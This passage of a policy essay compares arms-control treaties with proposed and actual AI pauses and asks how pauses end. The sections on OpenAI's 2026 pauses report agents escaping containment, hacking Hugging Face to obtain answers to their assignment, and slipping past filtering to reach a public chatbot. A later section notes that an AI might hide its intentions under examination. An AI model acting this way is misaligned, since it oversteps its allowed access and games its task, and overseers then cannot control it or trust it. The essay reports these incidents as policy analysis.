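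Coe and Vaynman give the example of Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. They argue that Saddam Hussein feared the United States would use what the inspectors learned to overthrow him. He had some reason to fear this, since the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams.

For a deal without inspectors, Coe and Vaynman work out when cheating does not pay. Leaving out the discount on future gains, their condition is:

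[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

- k is the cost of secretly trying to build the weapon for one period.
- λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds in that period.
- G is how much better off a successful cheat would be than one who was caught and punished.
- τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded.
- S is the surplus created by the deal, which the other side can use to reward compliance and can withdraw once it discovers cheating.

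Suppose k is 2, λ is 0.2 and S is 20. If G is 50, the deal holds as long as the chance of detection is at least 25 percent. If G is 80, it must be at least about 63 percent. Monitoring therefore has to be better when a breakout would be more decisive.

The condition has no end date in it. In this model a deal can last indefinitely, provided that cheating remains a bad bet.

The theory explains well which weapons governments agreed to limit. Battleships took years to build in yards that spies could watch, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, and the same governments never agreed to limit air forces. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses to some degree. American and Soviet talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but SALT I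 succeeded after satellites had made launchers much easier to count.

Coe and Vaynman's account does less well at explaining why limits ended. Spotting a battleship was no harder in 1936 than in 1922, but Japan still left the Washington treaty. They also seem too confident about naval intelligence. They quote a British view that spies would readily detect any large excess in tonnage, but foreign attachés in Tokyo badly underestimated the size of Japan's new battleships.

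### Treaties with no end date that ended anyway

Neither the ABM Treaty nor the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 had an end date. The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Both treaties let either party withdraw with six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk, and the United States withdrew from both.

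The ABM Treaty survived a serious violation before it ended. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, recall that the Soviet Union built a prohibited radar at Krasnoyarsk and did not settle the matter until 1989. President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the treaty in 2002 because it did not allow the defences he wanted against missiles from countries such as North Korea, not because of Russian cheating.

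*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful limits have served several aims at once, and that the ABM Treaty's supporters used it to pursue disarmament, stability and national advantage. By 2001 the Bush administration no longer thought the treaty served American interests. Relations with Russia were fairly good, and the two countries signed a new treaty on nuclear warheads less than three weeks before the ABM Treaty ended.

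The INF Treaty depended on inspections from the start. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised it could not safely accept them itself. According to Coe and Vaynman, the eventual solution involved access to a single production facility and a sensor that could identify banned missiles without revealing details of the permitted ones.

The INF Treaty's missile ban had no end date, but its inspections ended on schedule in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a prohibited cruise missile, which Russia denied. The United States withdrew in August 2019 and sixteen days later tested a missile that the treaty would have banned. Concern about China, which had built many such missiles and had never joined the treaty, also influenced the American decision to withdraw.

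Egel and Vaynman argue that rivals can reach agreements when relations are tense, and they cite the INF Treaty as evidence. Their broader point is sound, since the Soviet violations of the ABM Treaty and SALT II didn't prevent the INF Treaty or START I. But the INF Treaty is an awkward example, because Reagan and Gorbachev had already met twice and relations were improving by 1987.

The ABM and INF treaties, which had no end date, each lasted about thirty years, roughly twice as long as START I or New START. They may have lasted longer partly because leaving them required a public decision. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* notes that two other open-ended treaties also broke down, the Treaty on Open Skies, which allowed observation flights over members' territory, and the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. But the Partial Test Ban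 Treaty, also open-ended, has been in force since 1963. Looking only at the open-ended treaties that ended would make permanent terms seem much weaker than they are.

The comparison also shows a weakness in the numerical example above, which compares a five-year term with a *binding* ten-year one. The typical agreement in Koremenos's sample has a withdrawal clause, so governments are rarely bound for the full term. In practice, they usually choose between an agreement that ends unless it is renewed and one that continues until a government withdraws.

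### Sixteen cases and five outcomes

The table below sorts the temporary limits from the earlier sections into the five outcomes. It treats the two naval treaties as one case and leaves out SALT II, which never took effect. The last column lists any other outcome that would also be defensible.

| Limit | What was meant to end it | Outcome | Other defensible outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaties, 1922–36 | Expiry date, or notice | Lapsed into competition | Broken before its term |
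| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61 | Expiry date until the end of 1959, then none | Broken before its term | Lapsed into competition |
| NPT, first 25 years | Vote in 1995 | Lasting regime | None |
| Interim Agreement, 1972 | Expiry date | Lapsed, still observed | Lasting regime |
| Nuclear test moratoriums since 1991 | Expiry dates at first, then none | Lapsed, still observed | Lasting regime |
| START I, 1994–2009 | Expiry date | Lapsed, still observed | Lasting regime |
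| New START, 2011–26 | Expiry date | Lapsed, still observed | Broken before its term |
| Interim Iran deal, 2013 | Expiry date | Lasting regime | Renewed repeatedly |
| Full Iran deal, 2015 | Several expiry dates | Broken before its term | None |
| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974 | Condition | Lasting regime | None |
| California reactor ban, 1976 | Condition | Lasting regime | None yet reached |
| Whaling ban, 1982 | Review by 1990 | Lasting regime | None yet reached |
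| Digital customs duties, 1998 | Expiry date | Lapsed, still observed | Renewed repeatedly |
| Swiss crop ban, 2005 | Expiry date | Renewed repeatedly | None |
| German reactor shutdown, 2011 | Expiry date | Lasting regime | None |
| US virus research pause, 2014 | Condition | Lasting regime | Renewed repeatedly |

Some of these labels are generous. The interim Iran deal counts as leading to a lasting regime because a fuller agreement replaced it, although that agreement broke down within a few years. The virus research pause gave way to a review system that the government has since halted. New START's label is based on the situation in March 2026, a month after the treaty expired, and doesn't account for Russia's suspension in 2023. The label for digital duties is right only if most governments still aren't charging them.

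The whaling and California bans fit the scheme badly because neither has ended. They count as lasting regimes here because they work like permanent prohibitions, but leaving them out would be just as reasonable.

Those choices have a large effect on the totals:

| Outcome | Count in the table | Lowest defensible count | Highest defensible count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting regime | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Renewed repeatedly | 1 | 1 | 4 |
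| Lapsed, still observed | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Lapsed into competition | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Broken before its term | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The combined total for the last two outcomes varies much less. Three or four of the sixteen limits lapsed into competition or broke down early, depending on how one classifies New START. All of these were arms limits, where one side's gain could threaten the other, and none of the seven civilian bans ended that way.

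The table has far too few cases to separate the effect of an end date from the difference between arms and civilian technology. Two of the nine limits that always had an expiry date led to a lasting regime, compared with five of the other seven, so end dates may appear to stop temporary limits from becoming permanent. But four of those five were civilian bans, including the whaling and California bans. Without those two, the comparison is two of nine against three of five.

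### Why the count is not a probability

Three of the sixteen temporary limits ended badly, but that isn't a reliable estimate of the overall rate because these cases are famous, and agreements often become famous by failing dramatically or lasting unexpectedly. Koremenos drew agreements at random partly to avoid this problem, and many of those are obscure deals on subjects such as food aid. For example, four agreements on American farm exports to Taiwan between 1957 and 1967 followed one another, with changes to the goods and amounts.

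The sample also includes only limits that someone introduced. If Coe and Vaynman are right, governments mostly make arms agreements when they can detect cheating without revealing too much, so limits that would have been harder to monitor, and perhaps more likely to collapse, are mostly missing. A new limit on a technology that is hard to monitor could therefore do worse than the past cases suggest.

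The sixteen cases are also not independent, so they carry less information than sixteen separate trials would. The Interim Agreement, START I and New START involved the same two rivals and many of the same institutions and procedures. The first Iran deal led directly to the second, and the memory of the failed test moratorium of 1958–61 shaped American policy on later moratoriums.

Even sixteen independent cases chosen at random would leave the true rate of lapses into competition very uncertain. If one of the sixteen lapsed, a standard 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.2 to 30 percent. A more useful study would follow a random sample of temporary agreements past their end dates and record what the parties did next.

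## What AI pauses have been proposed or tried, and how do they end?

Nobody has paused frontier AI development as a whole. Most halts so far have covered one company's models and lasted less than a month. The proposals go much further and differ most in how they would end. Some would end on a set date, more would end when a condition is met, and one bill would ban superintelligence permanently.

### Pauses with a date

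In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. It asked governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" if the labs refused. More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed the letter, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a release from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, but no leading lab paused.

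The letter called for a pause of at least six months, though people remember it as a six-month pause. It suggested that labs use the time to write shared safety rules, but it did not make the end of the pause depend on those rules or specify what should happen after six months.

*Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) reports that Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, now calls the letter premature. The models of 2023 could not act as coherent agents, deceive people or carry out cyberattacks. Amodei compares studying their alignment, meaning whether they behave as people intend, to learning human psychology from bacteria. This is a good objection to a short fixed term, because a pause that starts too early ends before there is anything useful to study. It is a weaker objection to shared safety rules, which labs could have begun drafting in 2023 and which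 Amodei now wants.

Plan A, which the AI Futures Project calls "a recommendation, not a prediction", also has later dates and a condition. In the early 2030s, the United States and China would raise a shared ceiling on AI ability at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, they would stop at AI about as capable as the greatest human geniuses, keep it in guarded data centers, and have it work on alignment.

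The 2040 restart date is less firm than it looks. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, separates the restart into two steps. Around 2040, once people are very certain that the AIs are fully aligned, they give the AIs the final say over such things as nuclear weapons. Building superintelligence would need stronger proof, and it follows soon afterwards in the story only "for narrative flow". If the AIs needed until 2100 to be sure, "we should give them until 2100".

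So 2040 is an estimate of when the condition will be met. The planners want to reach the first step quickly, because they expect the deal to break down if it lasts for decades, and they calculate that a cheat with a small hidden stock of chips could build something decisive after more than ten years. If alignment were still unsolved in 2050, these would be reasons to restart, but the condition for restarting would not be met. The condition would presumably take priority, since the plan exists to avoid building superintelligence unsafely, but the deal would by then have lasted longer than its designers think is safe.

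### Pauses with only a condition

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has no target date. It would hold back superintelligence "until such a time as it can be developed safely" and for "as long as is necessary to solve critical alignment challenges", but neither phrase gives inspectors a test they could apply.

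The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Some models already exceed the upper limit, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train new ones on that scale. The halt would therefore begin somewhat below the frontier, and better training methods would allow permitted runs to produce more capable models.

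An executive council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. MIRI's researchers deliberately limit the number of parties that must consent to changes in the terms. This avoids the problem of Finke's 33 states, but the United States and China could still deadlock.

The second condition-only proposal is a public statement from October 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would end only with "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The scientific condition could be met without the public one. Switzerland's ban on GM crops, for example, continued after a research programme produced reassuring results.

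The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March, would stop companies from building new data centers "until legislation is enacted that safeguards the public" against AI's dangers. Congress could meet that condition without any scientific progress. It could also end the moratorium with a weak law, or prolong it by failing to agree on a strong one.

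### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a broader bill on 3 September 2026. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, the bill would "permanently ban" superintelligence but pause other advanced AI development only "until a federal regulator has established safety rules". The government would also have to seek international agreements so that nobody builds superintelligence elsewhere.

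The condition for ending the pause is easy to understand, and the government has the power to meet it. The same was true of the condition on the 2014 pause in funding virus research. California's condition for new reactors is much harder to meet.

Even after the regulator lifted the bill's temporary pause, the permanent ban on superintelligence might still cover much of what the labs wanted to build. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence to include a system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. MIRI's researchers use the word for AI substantially smarter than humans at *all* cognitive tasks. Under the bill's definition, a system that only matched people at many tasks could count as superintelligence, and today's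 best models arguably come close.

Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the sponsors announced the bill without releasing its full text, and that it was unclear at the time how much support it would get. The bill has not become law.

### Slowing down without stopping

Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier AI progress without halting it. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asks the US government to support an international effort to "develop the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately ..." automated AI development. The statement doesn't call for a halt or specify when to slow down, by how much or until when.

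Two months later, Amodei (2026) made a more direct appeal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," and adding that progress would still seem fast. The essay contains something close to an end term. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, quotes Amodei's warning that pacing in democracies "will be limited by the lead that U.S. companies have" over authoritarian states, above all China. If American labs slowed down by more than that lead, Chinese developers would pull ahead.

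The labs can use their lead over Chinese companies to slow down only once. MIRI's researchers estimated in 2025 that an American pause might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A slowdown on Amodei's terms would therefore have to end when the lead ran out, whether or not the safety work was finished, unless China joined in.

In September, the companies committed to less than a slowdown. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same. Amodei's other proposals, such as common safety standards and a speed limit on AI that improves itself, depended on rival labs or governments. Having evaluators inside a lab does not slow development, though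 it could make a later promise to slow down more believable.

### Who would decide that a pause is over?

| Proposal | End term | Who would decide | If nobody acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | Six months or more | Not specified | Unclear |
| Plan A | AI is fully aligned, perhaps in 2040 | The United States and China | Pause continues |
| MIRI draft treaty | Superintelligence can be developed safely | A council led by the United States and China | Halt continues |
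| October 2025 statement | Scientific consensus and public support | Not specified | Ban continues |
| Data center bill | Congress passes AI safeguards | Congress | Moratorium continues |
| Superintelligence bill, pause | A regulator has rules in place | The new regulator | Pause continues |
| Superintelligence bill, ban | None | Congress, by repealing it | Ban continues |

All of these limits except the 2023 letter's would continue by default, so anyone who fears an endless pause has reason to look closely at who would decide when to end them. The superintelligence bill is the clearest on this, because one agency would write the rules and people could see whether it had done so. The 2025 statement is the vaguest, though it is a short public statement and wasn't meant to be legislation. A treaty based on it would have to specify which scientists count and how to measure public support.

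### OpenAI's first pause

OpenAI has halted some of its own work twice, both times after its agents got past the limits on a test or training environment. In July 2026, Axios reports, more than a thousand agents escaped containment during an exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers to their assignment.

OpenAI first stopped running its frontier models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. It then checked each kind of work separately before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI disclosed this on 18 August, after the two weeks were over, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026) dates the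 first halt to July.

OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, while it did smaller runs to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". This condition is much like the ones in the proposals and just as vague about how much evidence would be enough.

OpenAI lost some research time to the slowdown, but it did not delay the next model's release for long. The August post described Astra as an upcoming model that might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

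### OpenAI's second pause

On 20 September an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be training on a stored copy of the web found a gap in the filtering and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had "validated that the gap is resolved and performed additional red-teaming", according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). In red-teaming, testers attack the system to find its weaknesses.

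OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September. According to a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), ChatGPT and the service for outside developers kept running, and OpenAI would begin a new training run with more alignment measures instead of restarting the one in which the agent escaped.

OpenAI resumed work on 1 October, "after 11 days of suspension", according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). That figure covers the whole episode, counted from the escape. OpenAI decided on the wider pause between 20 and 25 September, so most of the affected work stopped for between six and eleven days.

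This pause ended roughly as promised and left rules behind. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company tightened security and barred internet access. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out standing requirements, including reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and before release. The recombinant DNA pause also left lasting precautions, but Berg and his colleagues had to agree on them with other scientists at Asilomar, while OpenAI chose its own condition and decided for itself that it had met it.

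### Halts by regulators, Amazon and local governments

Three earlier halts stopped people from using AI systems that already existed. None of them stopped a developer from training a new one.

| Halt | What stopped | Began | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's moratorium | Police use of its facial recognition software | June 2020 | Extended without an end date in May 2021 |
| Italy's block | Access to ChatGPT in Italy | 31 March 2023 | 28 April 2023 |
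| US order | Access to Anthropic's two most advanced models | 12 June 2026 | 1 July 2026 |
| OpenAI's first pause | Some reinforcement learning | July or early August 2026 | After two weeks, except for the largest run |
| OpenAI's second pause | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 20 September 2026 | 1 October 2026 |

Italy's data protection authority provisionally ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because it saw no legal basis for using the data in training and no check on users' ages. OpenAI then blocked ChatGPT in Italy. In April the authority gave the company a list of requirements, such as publishing a clearer privacy notice and letting people object to the use of their data, with most due by 30 April. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April. A regulator can get a quick result by setting a short list of achievable tasks, but nobody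 has a comparable list for safe superintelligence.

The Commerce Department issued the American order, using export controls to make Anthropic withdraw the two models, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare. The models were available again after nineteen days. This shows that the US government can take a frontier model off the market almost immediately, even without a licensing law.

Amazon's moratorium was the only halt in the table with a fixed term, and the only one to become indefinite. It was meant to last one year, and Amazon said it hoped Congress would use the time to pass rules on facial recognition. Congress passed none, and Amazon extended the halt "until further notice". Amazon could easily afford this because the police were a tiny part of its business, and other companies kept selling facial recognition to them.

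American states and localities have also tried time-limited moratoriums on data centers. St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year halt in August 2025. DeKalb County, Georgia, began with a shorter one that year and extended it into 2026. Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium on large data centers that would have lasted until November 2027, but the governor vetoed it in April 2026. Most of these measures are about land, water and electricity bills. A developer blocked by one can usually build in another county, so the measures may affect where compute is located more than how much of it there is.

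### How much do short halts tell us about a long pause?

They show that a frontier lab can stop its most advanced work and restart it within days. That was not obvious beforehand, because labs work on tight schedules and face heavy competition. OpenAI says its pause set it back against competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the company's proposals. But the company survived, and it told Condon that it expects to "hit pause" again.

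We can learn very little from the halts about whether a long pause would end in a faster race, because there was hardly any overhang to release. If compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, it grows by about 5 percent in two weeks (2^(2/26) ≈ 1.05), compared with a thousandfold over five years. OpenAI's researchers also kept their jobs and their plans.

They are an equally poor test of whether a pause would become permanent. OpenAI wanted to resume, was the one losing out by waiting, and needed no one else's consent. Under a treaty, a government that gained from the pause could refuse to end it. Amazon's case is a slightly better test, because its halt continued past its end date when the law it had hoped for did not pass, but Amazon can still drop the policy whenever it likes.

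OpenAI's pause differs most from an arms agreement in verification. Reuters reported that OpenAI said publicly on 23 October that training had resumed three weeks earlier. That delay is harmless when a company is fixing a security problem, but under an arms agreement three weeks of undisclosed work could be a breakout. A rival would not accept a system in which the other side announced its own compliance whenever it was ready.

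The halts also depended on what each company was willing to give up. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too, according to Bernie Sanders's Senate office. None of the halts so far has met that condition, so they don't show whether rivals would stop together even if each preferred to.

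### What followed the September endorsements?

Amodei's essay appeared on the morning of 12 September 2026. Within nine hours, Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk had endorsed it or its direction, according to Berkowitz. Siddiqui reports that Altman had already talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs. David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, people would know it had been a bid to shape regulation in their favour or an election-season stunt.

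Later that month, Condon reports, Trump agreed with Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers, then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI also paused for a second time that month because an agent had escaped, but no rival had agreed to match the pause. Beijing Business Today (北京商报) reported that Anthropic had suspended some non-essential training after its own security incidents and moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work.

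On 30 November both companies published more specific ideas. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation and listed voluntary steps by Anthropic. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the principles cover risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit and pacing. The speed limit is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model helps build a better one.

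As its own contribution to the speed limit, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei acknowledges that this is far shorter than the 60 days or more that the essay proposes, as quoted by Reece (2026) in *Today's AI safety posts*. Each wait is a fixed-term limit that lapses by default, and Anthropic describes the whole policy as an experiment.

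Reece thinks 14 days would still be effective against a runaway loop. Häggström (2026) is scathing in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. In September he had compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading the new essay, he thought slowing to 85 km/h would have been a more accurate comparison.

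Häggström's argument is stronger if the aim is to gain time. He assumes for illustration that six more generations of models might separate the start of recursive self-improvement from a dangerous level of ability. Six 14-day waits add up to 84 days, and researchers could presumably keep using the previous model throughout. The wait is still useful because it prevents a new model from starting work on its successor immediately, which gives people a chance to notice problems first, but this makes it closer to a quality check than a slowdown.

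In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argue for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, instead of how fast it is developed. Labs would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each threshold, and the limits could rise as confidence grew. The proposal does not define the first threshold. In a separate statement on its policy priorities, OpenAI promised to push for international approaches to "determining when and how development should slow or stop".

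The AI Futures Project wants a much stronger measure. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then trying very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American labs would resume "as slowly as possible without losing to China". The pause would end with the negotiations, in either a treaty or a reluctant restart. The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 also began alongside talks, but collapsed before the parties signed a treaty.

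Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. This reflects a disagreement with Lifland about how much time safety requires. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so a slowdown in the US alone can't be enough. Amodei seems to expect that careful work by the companies, with some domestic regulation, could reduce the risk that far sooner. If Lifland is right, the waits and evaluators that the labs have offered are useful mainly as practice for an agreement that nobody has begun to negotiate.

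## Why might a temporary AI pause become permanent?

The halts of 2026 were too short to show whether a long AI pause would end, so the fear that one would become permanent rests mostly on argument. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, made the fullest case in 2023 in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*. He worries that nobody will be able to prove AI safe, so governments will keep extending a pause they meant to be short, with help from groups that dislike AI for other reasons. Enforcing the ban for decades would then take a degree of global control that could itself do lasting damage.

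### What the 10–50 percent estimate covers

Barnett put the chance of an indefinite pause at between 10 and 50 percent. An indefinite pause here means legal restrictions that have no fixed, predictable expiry date and that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years compared with a world without them. Advanced AI means AI that can do nearly all human intellectual work at a running cost below $25 per hour of thinking. The estimate is therefore not the chance that a temporary pause becomes permanent.

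A ban that delayed such AI by eleven years and then ended could therefore count, as could a law meant to be permanent from the start or safety rules so strict that they work like a ban. Barnett gives no separate number for a temporary pause that governments keep extending. In the comments, he denied claiming that a short pause was very likely to become indefinite.

### Do the precedents fit?

Barnett's main precedent is Germany's three-month reactor shutdown of 2011, which ended in permanent closures. The shutdown shows that a short pause can give a government time to pass a lasting ban. But Germany already had a plan to leave nuclear power, and the closures largely restored it. After an AI pause, a government would have no earlier ban to restore, though legislators might have a new one ready, as Sanders and Casar now do.

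Barnett's essay also wrongly lists the 1958 nuclear test moratorium among those that governments later made into law, in this case through the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The moratorium had already given way to a record burst of testing before the treaty, so it supports the fear that a pause will lead to a faster race at least as well as the fear that a pause will never end.

The bans on human cloning and on making heritable edits to human genes are better examples, and Barnett sees no sign of when they might end. However, no country expects to dominate its rivals by cloning people.

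### Can anyone prove that an AI is safe?

Barnett thinks governments would extend an AI pause by default because he knows of no way to strictly prove that a new system is safe. The main difficulty is that an AI might hide its intentions even under close examination. If companies had to prove that their AIs were not hiding their intentions, he doubts they could do so within decades, or perhaps even centuries.

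California's ban on new nuclear reactors has lasted because it stays in force until there is an approved way to dispose of nuclear waste. A requirement to prove that AI is safe would be even harder to meet, because engineers know what a waste repository should look like but not what would count as proof of AI safety.

A pause doesn't have to require proof, though. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests lifting the restrictions once alignment research has a record of solving problems over several years and experts agree that its methods work. It also calls for strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored development project. People could conceivably meet these conditions, but they could also argue for years about whether they had.

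World leaders might add their own conditions for ending a pause, such as a solution to mass unemployment or to the concentration of power. Each added condition makes the pause less likely to end. Suppose a treaty had five independent conditions, each with an 80 percent chance of being met within ten years. The chance of all five being met in that time would be only about one in three (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33).

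Barnett also argues that an overhang could keep a pause going indefinitely, because governments that fear a sudden jump in ability and a faster race when it ends may prefer to extend it again. This is plausible, but the arms cases offer little support for it. In 1961 the Soviet Union had years of untested bomb designs waiting, and that did not make Khrushchev reluctant to resume testing.

### Supporters with other reasons

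People who want to protect jobs, or who prefer the status quo, could take over a pause that began for safety reasons. Barnett calls this hijacking, but such people may support the pause from the start. MIRI's researchers point out that a halt would also appeal to people with no fear of misaligned AI, since it would reduce unemployment and misuse.

Concern for AI systems themselves could also make a temporary pause permanent. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) surveyed experts on whether computers could have minds that deserve moral consideration, and asked about a moratorium lasting until 2040. Respondents' uncertainties included whether the moratorium would stay temporary or block valuable developments indefinitely.

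This part of Barnett's argument has the best historical support, since the Swiss crop ban and the whaling ban both outlasted the research they were supposed to wait for.

According to Astral Codex Ten, David Manheim, who took part in the same 2023 debate as Barnett, doubted that a policy would stay in place indefinitely if people agreed it was irrelevant. He may be right, but reaching that agreement is the hard part, as the whaling commission's near-even split in 2006 showed.

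The comparison with whaling fails because the United States and China would lose a great deal from an AI pause and, under MIRI's draft, would have the main say in ending it. People with other reasons for wanting a pause could more easily prolong it through domestic politics, where voters worried about their jobs far outnumber the owners of AI companies.

How a pause begins may also affect how easily it ends. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) expects a moratorium designed by pragmatic officials to be easier to end than one won by a mass movement that has stigmatized superintelligence itself.

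A pause could also formally end but continue through regulation. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission projected that nuclear power would supply 55.8 percent of the country's electricity by 2000. The share has been about 20 percent since the late 1980s, according to *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, a 2023 reply to Barnett. The essay attributes the shortfall to steadily tightening safety rules, though rising costs and weak demand also contributed. An AI regulator could likewise lift a moratorium and then approve almost nothing.

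### The reward for resuming

The strongest reason to expect a pause to end is that a country could gain so much by breaking it. Barnett thinks a country that broke a global pause might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. He compares this with tax havens, which governments have failed to eliminate even though the havens gain much less. A commenter on his essay adds a military incentive, since the first country with such AI could mass-produce missile defences and then bomb every rival's chip factories.

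Earlier bans that lasted did not face comparable pressure. The naval treaties are closer to AI, and they collapsed once Japan gave notice that it would withdraw. If AI is as valuable as Barnett thinks, a weakly enforced pause is more likely to end in a race than to become permanent.

*Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* questions whether governments would act on the prospect of wealth from AI. Politicians have only other people's word that AI will make a country rich, and they have heard similar promises about other technologies. This argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now, because governments have since seen AI do a great deal of valuable work.

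The incentive to defect also depends on how dangerous governments think AI is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a state acting purely in its own interest and finds that a moratorium is its best strategy once the harm from losing control of AI is great enough, relative to the other factors. The paper cites growing official concern as a reason for hope, such as the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. But governments give up little by signing a declaration, and Trump refused to slow AI development three years later.

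If the model is right, a pause should become less stable as safety research succeeds, because governments will have less to fear from losing control of AI. The pause would then end at about the right time, provided governments judge the danger correctly. But they might become complacent after a few quiet years and resume development too early.

### Would a lasting pause need a police state?

Barnett argues that only a very strong global authority could prevent defection for more than a few decades. His argument depends on the falling cost of training. He uses one estimate of the human brain's computing power to infer that developers should eventually be able to train human-level AI with about 10^24 FLOP, an amount of computation that cost around $1 million in 2023.

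Restricting hardware would delay AI development for only a limited time. The price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. If a ban on chip-making raised prices to eleven times their old level, continued improvement at that rate would cancel the increase in about seven to ten years. A commenter objected that such a ban would also remove much of the profit that funds better chips, so progress would probably slow.

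Better algorithms are even harder to control, because small teams can find them and share them as text. Barnett concludes that preventing this would take worldwide surveillance and police powers over what people normally consider free speech. He quotes an earlier essay by Bostrom that imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones that the authorities monitor for forbidden activity.

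Nora Belrose, another participant in the 2023 debate, thought the global government needed to enforce a ban would "greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny", which Belrose counts as an existential catastrophe in itself. Even if the pause ended, the powers created to enforce it might remain. Barnett makes a related point about Germany, where political attitudes in the east still show the influence of communist rule decades after reunification.

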